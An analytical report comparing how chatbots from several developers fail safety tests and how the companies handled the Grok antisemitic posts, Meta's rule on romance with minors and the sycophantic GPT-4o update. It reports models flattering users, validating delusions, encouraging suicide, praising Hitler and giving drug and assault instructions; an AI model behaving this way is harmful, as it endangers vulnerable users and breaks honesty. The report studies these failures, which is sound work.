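When testers give every chatbot the same prompts, they control how many each one receives, and they read every answer. ChatGPT's larger audience therefore gives it no extra chances to fail, and a failure counts whether or not a journalist would have noticed it. Any difference in failure rates between chatbots that is too large to be chance comes from the model or the safeguards around it.

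### Antisemitic and extremist content

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has published two comparisons. One, *Generating Hate* (March 2025), tested how far OpenAI's GPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama agreed with 86 statements about Jews, Israel and conspiracy theories. Each model answered 8,600 times by choosing one of four letters, which researchers converted into a score from 1 (most biased) to 4 (least biased). Llama scored worst overall and Gemini best, while GPT and Claude showed the most bias against Israel.

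The averages leave out refusals, which made up 26% of Llama's answers and 1% of Gemini's, so a model got no credit for declining to answer an offensive question. The format is also unlike normal use, since few people ask a chatbot to fill in a survey.

ADL's second comparison is more realistic. Between August and October 2025, researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models, using survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, images and requests to summarise documents. Scores ranged from 80 out of 100 for Claude to 21 for Grok, according to Particle's *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism*.

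The score measures how well a model recognised and rebutted hateful ideas, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot produces them unprompted, as Grok did in July. The models did worst when summarising documents, where some presented the case for a hateful theory without a warning or counterargument. A user who asked for a neutral summary may have wanted that, but ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) also describes clearer failures, such as a video script that blamed "Jewish-controlled central banks" for every economic collapse.

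The researchers began these chats weeks after xAI deleted the retired instructions behind Grok's July posts, so those instructions can't explain why Grok came last. Its low score fits the view that the problem lay partly in training. But ADL's press release doesn't name the model versions, so it is unclear whether the researchers tested Grok 3 or Grok 4.

Test results can also end up in the incident records. The OECD's automated monitor has an entry for the ADL test, *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). Anyone who treated that entry and the ADL scores as separate evidence against xAI would be counting the same finding twice.

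### Conversations with simulated teenagers

In 2025 researchers at Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford posed as teenagers with symptoms of 13 mental health conditions to test ChatGPT with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Meta AI with Llama 4. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rates the risk of teenagers using any of them for mental health support as "unacceptable".

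Claude did better than the others at connecting symptoms that a tester mentioned in separate messages, and it kept returning to them when the tester changed the subject. In one exchange, a tester posing as a teenager who wanted to leave school on a sudden impulse wrote that it would only be for a semester. Claude replied that this might be a mental health episode and urged the user to talk to someone that day. Meta AI answered the same message by calling a semester "a manageable break", and soon asked where the user would go first.

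Gemini's version for teenagers praised a user who claimed to receive messages about the future. Claude also made mistakes, such as focusing on digestion when a tester with signs of an eating disorder wrote that eating caused pain.

The testers used teenagers' accounts where they could, but Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults and offers no such accounts. Claude, which did best, was therefore tested without any special protections for minors. The shared rating doesn't show how large its lead was. The versions may also have changed during the four months of testing reported in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and updated it in October.

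All four chatbots usually responded well to a single message that plainly mentioned suicide, but they did much worse in long conversations where symptoms emerged gradually. In a later assessment, Common Sense Media credited ChatGPT with "meaningful progress" for teenagers but found that it became less safe as conversations went on. A chatbot can therefore pass a single-prompt test and still respond unsafely to teenagers in long conversations.

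The assessment left out Grok and covered mental health rather than romance, so it can't show whether Meta was unusual in allowing its chatbots to flirt with minors.

### Sycophancy and delusions

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic used an AI agent to carry out 50 investigations of each model, with about 100 turns per investigation. Anthropic also used thousands of other simulated conversations and some hand-built scenarios. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, every model was sometimes sycophantic. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to validate a simulated user's delusions, usually after some resistance.

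OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more likely than the Claude models to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions that the help included detailed instructions for making drugs. A single misuse score for OpenAI would have averaged o3, one of the most cautious models, with several of the least cautious.

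Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to grade the answers, which could have favoured its own models. That possible bias makes the finding that o3 beat Claude Opus 4 more credible. The test format also suited OpenAI's reasoning models poorly, so o3's lead may have been larger than it appeared.

Claude did better in shorter tests. *The Psychogenic Machine*, from September 2025, introduced 16 scenarios in which a user's delusion hardens in stages over 12 turns. In turns 7 to 9, for example, the user comes to treat the chatbot as a sole confidant. A Claude 4 model did best at not confirming the delusion, refusing harmful requests and suggesting help. If Claude's resistance tends to fade, as Anthropic found with Opus 4, a 12-turn test may be too short to detect this.

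Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London went further, with conversations of up to 116 turns. They invented "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports the results, from April 2026:

| Model | Risk | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
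| GPT-4o | High | Agreed that Lee's medication dulled his perception of the simulation |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | High | Encouraged suicide in mystical language |
| Gemini 3 Pro | High | Described his family as a threat to his bond with the chatbot |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | Refused to present the delusion as fact in a letter to his family, and offered a different letter |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | Told him to stop chatting and call someone |

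The two safer models became more cautious as the conversation grew longer. Luke Nicholls, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that this progress shows safer behaviour is technically feasible, and that "not all labs are making time" for the necessary research. This is a good argument for the care explanation, because xAI and Google can hardly claim that nobody knew how to prevent such answers when two competitors had already done so. But the comparison isn't entirely even, because xAI built Grok 4.1 Fast for speed, while Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's top model.

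*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for covering only five models and for using an adaptive script. Every chatbot received the same opening, but Lee's later messages depended partly on the replies. A chatbot that flattered Lee early could therefore face a more deluded Lee later. Real users change this way too, so the method is realistic, but it can turn a small difference between two models into a large one.

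### False claims in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has regularly tested chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. According to Euronews (2025), in August 2025 it asked about ten claims in three ways: neutrally, as though the claim were true, and as someone who wanted to spread it, which makes 30 prompts for each chatbot. NewsGuard (2025) published scores for named chatbots for the first time in that audit. The table shows these scores beside the ADL scores from about the same period. The NewsGuard figures come from The Decoder, except Grok's, which comes from Notebookcheck.

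| Chatbot | ADL score out of 100 | Answers that repeated a false claim | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 80 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| ChatGPT | 57 | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| DeepSeek | 50 | Not tested | |
| Gemini | 49 | 17% | 7% to 34% |
| Meta (Llama for ADL, Meta AI for NewsGuard) | 31 | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| Grok | 21 | 33% | 19% to 51% |

Claude repeated a false claim in three answers and ChatGPT in twelve, which is unlikely to be chance. The difference between Grok's ten and ChatGPT's twelve could easily be chance. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17% in a year, but if the earlier audit also had 30 prompts, that is a rise from two answers to five. The intervals understate the uncertainty, because three prompts about the same claim are not independent.

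The results depend heavily on which claims are tested. NewsGuard counted both false claims and refusals as failures in its monthly audits. Its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) shows that the average failure rate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. In August it was 35%. Claude performed best that month but repeated an invented insult attributed to a Moldovan politician. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not repeat it.

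The results also depend on how refusals are counted. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Chatbots therefore got worse if refusals count as safe answers, but if refusals count as failures, the total failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

Later tests provide less information about individual companies. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives an average of more than 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that in July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots, which debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time on average. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*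 (2026) reports that the company Forum AI judged that 90% of answers about elections had problems with accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The tests' standards differ so much that it is pointless to compare one chatbot's rate in one test with another chatbot's rate in a different test.

### Whether the order of developers is stable

Five chatbots appear in both the ADL and NewsGuard comparisons. The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Without Claude, it drops to about −0.2. Five chatbots are too few for a precise estimate, but all of the agreement comes from Claude's first place in both tests. Among the other four, a chatbot's rank on antisemitism would not have helped predict its rank on false news.

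The order also changed over time:

| Developer | Hateful content | Delusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Between Gemini and Llama in March 2025; first in ADL's later test | Claude Opus 4 among the worst in mid-2025; Claude Opus 4.5 among the safest in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Between Gemini and Llama in March 2025; second of six later | GPT-4o high risk; GPT-5.2 low risk |
| Google | First of four in March 2025; fourth of six later | Gemini 3 Pro high risk |
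| Meta | Last of four in March 2025; fifth of six later | Not in the tests above |
| xAI | Last of six in ADL's later test | Grok 4.1 Fast high risk |

Google may have done worse on hateful content in ADL's second test because of the questions rather than the model, since ADL had completely changed its method. The evidence that OpenAI improved on delusions is stronger, because the same researchers gave Lee's conversations to both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Those two models differed more from each other than GPT-5.2 did from Claude. Knowing which model was tested is therefore more informative than knowing the company's reputation.

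Two patterns hold up fairly well. Claude did best or close to best in most of the tests from August 2025 onwards, and Grok did badly on hate and delusions but not especially badly on news. Claude and Grok tied in the Cybernews count of incidents for 2025 but were 59 points apart on ADL's scale. The number of users can't explain that gap, and ChatGPT, which has by far the most users, did not come last in ADL's test.

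Some of the gap may come from a deliberate choice by xAI rather than from negligence. Musk wanted a less politically correct Grok, and a chatbot designed to give fewer objections and warnings will tend to get a lower score from ADL.

### Test prompts and ordinary use

Google told NPR that the questions in its test were "rare" and not representative of normal use. NewsGuard answers this kind of objection in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, arguing that leading and malicious prompts are realistic because some users want confirmation of what they already believe and propagandists want material.

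Both points are fair, and they affect the ranking as well as the overall rates. A chatbot's failure rate in ordinary use is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f is its failure rate on one kind of prompt and each w is the share of prompts of that kind. Testers measure the failure rates but choose the shares themselves. In this invented example, one chatbot is better with ordinary users and the other with hostile ones:

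| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate on ordinary prompts | 2% | 4% |
| Failure rate on hostile prompts | 30% | 10% |
| Result of a test with half of each | 16% | 7% |
| Result in use, if 1% of prompts are hostile | 2.3% | 4.1% |

B scores better on the test but fails more often in use. Hostile prompts may still deserve more weight than their share of actual use, since one propagandist can spread a false article to thousands of readers. Testers who give them that extra weight are making a judgement about severity and should say so.

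### The programming interface and the consumer product

Many researchers send their prompts through an API, the interface that software developers use, because they can automate the process. But the consumer app may add its own system prompt, filters and memory. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok through their APIs and acknowledged that it couldn't tell which versions people were using in the apps.

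*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, compared ChatGPT's responses on its website with those from the API. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas. Research assistants copied the messages by hand into ChatGPT's website for half of the conversations. The other half used the API, with models that OpenAI's documentation presented as suitable for evaluating the chatbot.

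GPT-4o produced nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did somewhat better through the API. GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was about three times GPT-5's on the website, and the ratio was roughly twice as large through the API. Testing through the API thus overstated bad behaviour for one model and understated it for another from the same company, so no standard adjustment can correct an API ranking of several companies.

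The same researchers compared their API results from early October 2025 with an earlier test from mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and by October the proportions had roughly reversed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* warns on this basis that results go out of date quickly. The improvement was probably real, since OpenAI's own tests also found the updated GPT-5 much better than the August version, so anyone who relied on the August test in October would have been badly misinformed.

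### Graders and their interests

Three of the organisations that run these tests have an interest in the results. NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use to build safeguards, and ADL and Common Sense Media campaign on the subjects they test. ADL also counts some hostility to Zionism as antisemitism, a definition that others dispute. These interests could lead the organisations to exaggerate how badly chatbots perform in general, but give them no obvious reason to favour Anthropic. Claude did well in all three organisations' tests and in those run by university researchers.

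An automated grader may score a model too favorably if the two share blind spots. *AI Induced Psychosis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, used Grok-4 both to play the psychotic user and to grade the replies of eleven models. Human graders don't fully solve the problem. In the Princeton study, the correlation between two human graders' overall scores was only 0.52, and each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other.

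### Failures caused by an update

A test shows how a chatbot behaves only when someone runs it. A monthly test run at a random time would have had about a 13% chance of falling within the four days of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and a 2% chance of falling within the 16 hours between xAI's code update and the end of Grok's replies.

Even a well-timed test might have missed both failures. A tester who questioned Grok privately or through the API, instead of through the public @grok account, would probably have received answers without the retired instructions. GPT-4o could have done well on a test of factual accuracy or hate speech while it was praising users' worst ideas. Catching either failure before it reached the public would have required testing the complete product before its release, which only OpenAI and xAI could do.

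## How serious the harms were and what decisions led to them

Testing chatbots with identical prompts can show which one fails more often, but not how badly a failure hurts people or why a company released the chatbot in that condition. One grave failure can matter more than ten trivial ones, and a failure that managers approved is better evidence of how careful a company is than one that nobody could have foreseen.

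### What makes a harm severe

*Severe Human Rights Impact*, from the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework, gives a definition of severity that companies can use when they report on human rights. An impact is severe if it is bad enough on any one of three criteria: how grave the harm is, how many people it affects or could affect, and how easily those people could return to their earlier situation. Two events can therefore both be severe for different reasons.

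Assessments of AI incidents need a fourth part, the strength of the evidence that the AI system caused the harm. Weak evidence limits how much of an injury anyone can attribute to the developer, though it doesn't make the injury less severe.

How serious a harm is depends partly on who is affected. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that reinforces delusions, which is more dangerous for a user who already has psychosis. They point out that developers already try to predict users' ages and mental health risks, but that severity scales do not account for such differences.

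Whether a harm can be undone also depends on what needs restoring. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between containing the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing the system, and repairing the damage to society. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but the rollback didn't help a user who had already quit a job on the chatbot's advice.

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. This test suits Thongbue Wongbandue's last evening, when he set out to meet a chatbot. It is much harder to apply to someone whose delusions grew over months of flattering conversations, because no single message was decisive. Gomez and colleagues conclude that nobody can apply it to individual interactions in such cases. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more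 than 750 incidents and likewise found that some uncertainty about cause and severity is unavoidable.

### The MIT severity scale

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each AIID incident from "negligible" to "catastrophic" in 13 categories. Ten come from a taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. According to the MIT Risk Repository, the tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to tell what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

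A related survey of experts by the research group MIT FutureTech spells out the five levels for the ten older categories. Two of them are relevant here:

| Level | Physical harm | Toxic or malicious content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | At most moderately offensive content |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Highly offensive content, or harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
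| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | Targeted harassment, or incitement to violence affecting thousands |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to a million deaths | Large-scale coordinated attacks, or mass radicalisation |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Societal breakdown, or a global breakdown of truth and trust |

One suicide and 99 suicides would get the same rating. Ratings also depend on which scale is used. An incident that kills a small number of people is "severe", the second-highest level, on an older five-level scale in the AI Incident Database, but only in the middle of MIT FutureTech's scale.

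Levels can't be compared across categories either. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), written by the tracker's creator, does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm. But MIT's interactive chart lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which encourages them to compare ratings across categories.

The check of the ratings in 2026 leaves further doubts. The two expert reviewers each gave ten incidents a rating in ten categories, or 100 ratings per person. The MIT AI Risk Initiative measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

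κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The score squares each disagreement, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The reviewers' score of 0.31 means their disagreement, weighted this way, was 69% of what chance would have produced.

Several language models scored higher, but the comparison favours them, because the reviewers' settled answers probably contain fewer mistakes than either reviewer's first attempt. A model no more accurate than one reviewer could therefore appear to beat both. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three models that most clearly exceeded the reviewers' score on severity, but across all the classifications it repeated its own answer only 69% of the time, the lowest figure of any model. In Mylius's earlier spot checks, the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two levels.

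The 2026 check covered ten types of harm, while the tracker now has 13. If the check did not cover the three types added later, nobody has published a test of the ratings for psychological harm or child sexual exploitation, the categories most relevant to GPT-4o and Meta.

Gomez and colleagues applied a severity scale to ten incidents, including Grok's sexualised images and the psychological harm linked to chatbots. Regulators clearly treated these two as severe, but neither reached level 4 in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, and the method had no way to combine those ratings. For harms that don't occur as a single event, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses continuously and act when the losses exceed a set limit.

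### Ranking the three episodes

The ranking below defines each episode narrowly: Grok's posts of 8 July, Meta's rule on romantic conversations with minors, and the four days of the GPT-4o update. Few injuries are documented, so the middle two rows are judgements about what each failure could do to a person.

| Part of severity | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People reached | GPT-4o update | Grok's posts | Meta's rule |
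| Gravity for each person | Meta's rule | GPT-4o update | Grok's posts |
| Difficulty of undoing the harm | Meta's rule | GPT-4o update | Grok's posts |
| Evidence of causation | Grok's posts | GPT-4o update | Meta's rule |

OpenAI clearly ranks first for reach, since the updated model was the default in a product with about 500 million weekly users. The order of the other two is uncertain because nobody has published how many people saw Grok's posts or how many minors had romantic conversations with Meta's chatbots.

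Meta's rule ranks first for gravity because it concerned children, who may carry the effects of a sexualised conversation for years. It ranks last on causation because the published evidence consists of adults' test chats and does not identify a child who was hurt. The update ranks higher on causation because it flattered real users. Grok's posts were themselves the harm, so there is little to prove beyond Grok having written them. Grok's third place for gravity is the most debatable ranking. Someone who gives more weight to the fear that praise of Hitler causes among Jewish people, or to the encouragement it gives antisemites, could reasonably rank Grok higher.

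The order also changes if the episodes are defined more broadly. If OpenAI's episode covers GPT-4o's whole time in service, OpenAI ranks first on gravity too, because the lawsuits allege several deaths, though OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's. If Meta's episode covers all of its standards, it includes Wongbandue's death, for which the evidence of causation is better than in any case involving a child. If Grok's failures include the sexualised images from six months later, xAI's record includes thousands of images of children, many of which victims can never fully remove from circulation.

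Court cases are a poor measure of how severe the harms were. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. They are probably right about the range of harms people now allege, but the dates of lawsuits also depend on when families learn that they can sue. Penalties can be just as misleading. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the court ordered Meta to pay a total of $942 million, but the case was mostly about social media, so the sum doesn't measure the harm done by chatbots.

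### What scale can explain

Suppose a chatbot writes something terrible in one of every 10 million conversations. A developer that tries 100,000 test prompts has only about a 1% chance of seeing this before release. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, it will happen about ten times a day, and someone will eventually post a screenshot. Gemini's message telling a student to die may have been this kind of failure.

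If the failure occurs in one conversation out of 20, a developer that tries 100 suitable prompts has a 99.4% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). So the developer can't blame a failure this common on its number of users.

Suitable tests would probably have caught the problem in all three central episodes. Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, Meta's own staff could get its chatbot to break the rules within a few prompts, and users noticed GPT-4o's flattery right away. xAI would have needed to test Grok on hostile threads, and OpenAI would have needed a test that measured flattery, both of which were possible.

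Scale explains how quickly people found these failures. In its first statement on the July posts, quoted by CBS News, xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify where Grok's training needed work. Scale also multiplies the effect of each decision. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models for over 80% of AI deployments, so a mistake at one of them can appear in many products at once.

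### The decision behind each episode

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study based on more than 200 AIID incidents, treats intention as a spectrum. Some harms are unforeseeable and others are deliberate, but many result from a company's negligence or reckless disregard of an obvious danger. Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional because outsiders can rarely see how a company made its decisions. The three central episodes are unusual because they all left evidence of how those decisions were made.

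Meta's decision was the most deliberate, because its staff had approved the rule in writing. The document's other rules were so precise that an oversight is unlikely. For example, Global News reports that if a user asked for an image of children fighting, the rules allowed one of a boy punching a girl in the face but not one of a girl impaling another.

Meta's safety staff had also objected to romantic companions in early 2024, and Antigone Davis warned that letting adults create underage ones "sexualizes minors". According to a summary of a February meeting quoted by Reuters, Mark Zuckerberg asked staff to frame the policy around "choice and non-censorship" and to allow adults "racier" conversations. The summary is second-hand, but even on Meta's reading of the documents, he helped decide the limits. Nothing suggests that anyone at Meta wanted to hurt children. On Hoffmann's spectrum, approving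 romance with minors after such warnings is closest to recklessness.

OpenAI chose to release the version of GPT-4o that staff called HH. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, though published accounts don't say who made the final decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH was one of a handful of candidates that had scored well on intelligence and safety, so OpenAI could have released a different one. It picked the one that brought users back most often. When Turley began tracking usage figures in 2023, colleagues had questioned why it mattered how much people used the product.

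OpenAI already knew about the danger. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But its managers had good test results and only vague doubts to weigh against them, so negligence describes the release better than recklessness. The later decision to keep GG as the default is harder to excuse, because Sam Altman had by then publicly called recent versions too sycophantic.

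Two changes to Grok's instructions combined to cause the incident at xAI. The company deliberately loosened the published instructions, and it says it restored retired ones by mistake. But someone at xAI had originally written the retired instructions too, including the line about not being afraid to offend. xAI has not named the people responsible for either change. The company knew the risk because Grok had cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust in May, as PolitiFact recounts. When xAI loosened the instructions two months later, it either hadn't tested Grok on antisemitic threads or had run tests that missed the problem. That was careless, even if nobody foresaw that Grok would call itself "MechaHitler".

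The incident trackers don't record the decisions that led to harm. MIT reports that the share of intentionally caused incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, but the share involving fraud and scams rose too, so much of the increase probably reflects users' intentions rather than developers'. MIT also labels nearly all incidents "post-deployment", meaning that the harm occurred after release, but most of the decisions that exposed people to it came earlier.

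### Whether other companies make the same decisions

A defender of these companies could argue with good reason that every large developer sometimes overrules its safety staff, and that the public knows about these cases only because somebody leaked a document, sued or confessed. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers can see most hazards before anyone else and have the least incentive to report them. Willison found it understandable that Meta kept its standards confidential, though he wished AI companies were more open about such decisions.

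A clean public record is weak evidence that a secretive company made careful decisions. Suppose such a company makes ten reckless decisions and each has a 3% chance of becoming public. The chance that none does is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. A company that made no reckless decisions would certainly have a clean record, so a clean record is only about 1.4 times as likely for the careful company as for the reckless one. Google never published a technical cause for Gemini's reply to the student, and no court has released Anthropic's internal messages about how it weighs safety against growth. We therefore can't fairly compare what is known about decisions at Meta and OpenAI with the lack of information about decisions at Google and Anthropic.

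But the reply doesn't excuse the decisions that are known. Meta's decision to approve romance with minors would be no better if other companies had done the same. Outsiders can also compare developers on some decisions without waiting for a leak or an admission. Anyone could see that xAI published shared conversations by default, and The Wall Street Journal could compare Meta's romantic role-play with what its main competitors offered. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI released an update without such a test.

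## How the developers detected, explained and repaired their failures

A company that made a careless decision can still notice the harm early, stop it and tell the public honestly what went wrong. Six criteria cover most of what a good response involves: who noticed the failure first, how quickly the company contained it, how quickly it explained it, how much of the explanation outsiders can check, what the company did for the people harmed, and whether the same kind of failure happened again.

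| Criterion | xAI: Grok's posts | Meta: rule on minors | OpenAI: GPT-4o update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First to notice | Probably users of X | Its own safety staff, who objected in early 2024 | Some of its own testers, before release |
| Containment | About 16 hours after the code update | More than three months after The Wall Street Journal published its tests | New system prompt after three days, full rollback after about five |
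| Explanation | Four days after the posts | A short statement to Reuters, but no full account | Short post after five days, postmortem after eight |
| Can outsiders check it? | Partly, because xAI publishes Grok's prompts, but it kept its test results private | Hardly, because Meta withheld the revised standards | Partly, because the account is detailed, but it omits the A/B results |
| Remedy for those harmed | An apology and the removal of posts | Restrictions that protect teenagers in future | An earlier model for everyone, nothing for individuals |
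| Recurrence | Prompt failures before July, sexualised images afterwards | Romantic role-play with teenagers survived the first fix | The restored model also flattered users |

The containment times need interpretation, because a company has to notice a failure, decide to stop it and carry out the decision. The last step was easy for xAI, which only had to switch off one account's replies. OpenAI had to replace the model behind ChatGPT, which took around 24 hours. A faster replacement may be possible. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it can restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours and has tested this, though a planned test is easier than an emergency.

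The time a company takes to decide is better evidence of how much it cares about the harm. OpenAI concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving and changed the system prompt that night. xAI says it noticed the posts in the morning, but Grok kept replying until after 3 PM. Meta's staff objected to the rule in early 2024, and the company removed it in August 2025. Deleting the passage from the document would have taken minutes, so nearly all of that time was decision time.

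### Speed and candour

xAI was the fastest of the three to contain its failure, and it published the text of the instructions it blamed. But its account left out something it had done on the first night. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, logs on GitHub show that xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims from Grok's published prompt on the evening of 8 July. Four days later the company blamed only the retired instructions. It may have removed the line as a precaution, but an engineer who wanted to learn from the episode would need to know why it went, and whether Grok behaved differently without it. xAI deserves some credit here too, since the Journal could check this only because the company publishes Grok's prompts.

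In July three members of the House of Representatives, Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer, led a letter asking why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected Grok's training. xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, replied in August with a simpler explanation than the company had given before. She wrote that the posts were "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider, which obtained her reply, and that the incident involved no change to the model's parameters or training data.

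That does not answer the question, because a code update can trigger a failure that the model's training made possible. Suozzi still thanked the company for a thorough response.

OpenAI took longer to contain its failure but volunteered more information about it. It disclosed that some testers had found the model slightly off and that managers had released it anyway, neither of which was publicly known. It also admitted to "communication errors", since it had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it. OpenAI was most candid about the version it withdrew and wrote much less about the one it restored. It later told the Future of Life Institute that the rollback was a successful use of its emergency procedures. The rollback succeeded technically, but the restored version still flattered users.

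Meta acted within about two weeks of Reuters asking about its standards, but it explained the least of the developers. It called the permissive passages errors, which doesn't explain why legal, policy and engineering staff approved them. Senator Markey called their inclusion "inexplicable" even as an error. The fullest account of how Meta set its limits on romantic conversations came five months later, from documents that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit.

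OpenAI therefore ranks first for candour and xAI second, though xAI was faster. Meta ranks last for candour. It is also last for speed if its time starts with the Journal's article, but it acted fairly quickly if the time starts with Reuters' questions. All three companies mostly explained what the public could already see. OpenAI's admission about its testers is the main exception, and the best reason to rate its response above the others.

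### Repair and recurrence

None of the three did as well at repair. xAI had promised in May 2025 that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompt without review, but the July failure came through a code update that bypassed that safeguard. xAI promised more testing in July, but a few days later Grok 4 was calling itself "MechaHitler" again. The sexualised images that began in December had a different technical cause but came from the same public account, and testing the kinds of requests that X users send should have revealed the problem.

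Members of Congress had already seen a pattern. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, they asked whether xAI had followed a different testing process for an update on 14 May, shortly before Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. They were right to ask, because "unauthorized modification" explains who changed a prompt but not why nobody caught the result.

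Meta's first repair, in spring 2025, stopped sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors but still allowed romance. On 28 August, Common Sense Media (2025) published an assessment that found Meta AI readily promoted suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. At about the same time, Meta announced "interim changes" that covered most of those subjects. It also blocked minors from using personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", according to The Decoder (2025). Common Sense Media presumably tested the chatbot before these changes, so its findings can't show whether the changes worked.

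The companies did least for the people already harmed. On 8 July Grok gave detailed suggestions for breaking into the house of an X user and sexually assaulting him. The steps that Jewish Insider lists from Lim's letter, such as deleting the instructions and testing more before release, all concern the system rather than that user. OpenAI's rollback and Meta's new limits likewise protected later users. Families who believe a chatbot contributed to a death have mostly gone to court.

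### Public bots and small companies

A company can detect failures more easily when its chatbot posts in public. Suppose, for illustration, that one reader in 1,000 would report a vile reply. If the reply goes to one person in a private chat, the chance of a report is 0.1%. If 5,000 people read it on X, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. xAI credited X's users with helping it find such problems.

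Damage from a public chatbot is harder to contain, because thousands of people may have read and copied a reply before anyone at the company sees it. The developer of a private chatbot has more time, but only if it checks the conversations. In March 2025, OpenAI had the conversation logs but was not yet searching them for signs of distress. Its failures were harder to detect than xAI's, but it had far more staff and data for the task.

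xAI's speed in July therefore deserves less credit than the number of hours suggests. It learned of the failure almost for free and could stop it with one switch. The same advantages make the recurrences harder to excuse.

A small company needs fewer approvals to switch something off, but it also has fewer people to test an update or watch its effects overnight. xAI had only two or three people on its AI safety team for most of 2025. But size doesn't determine how quickly a company responds. OpenAI removed its searchable chat links within days, while xAI, which had more exposed users, had not even replied to a reporter.

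### How often companies respond at all

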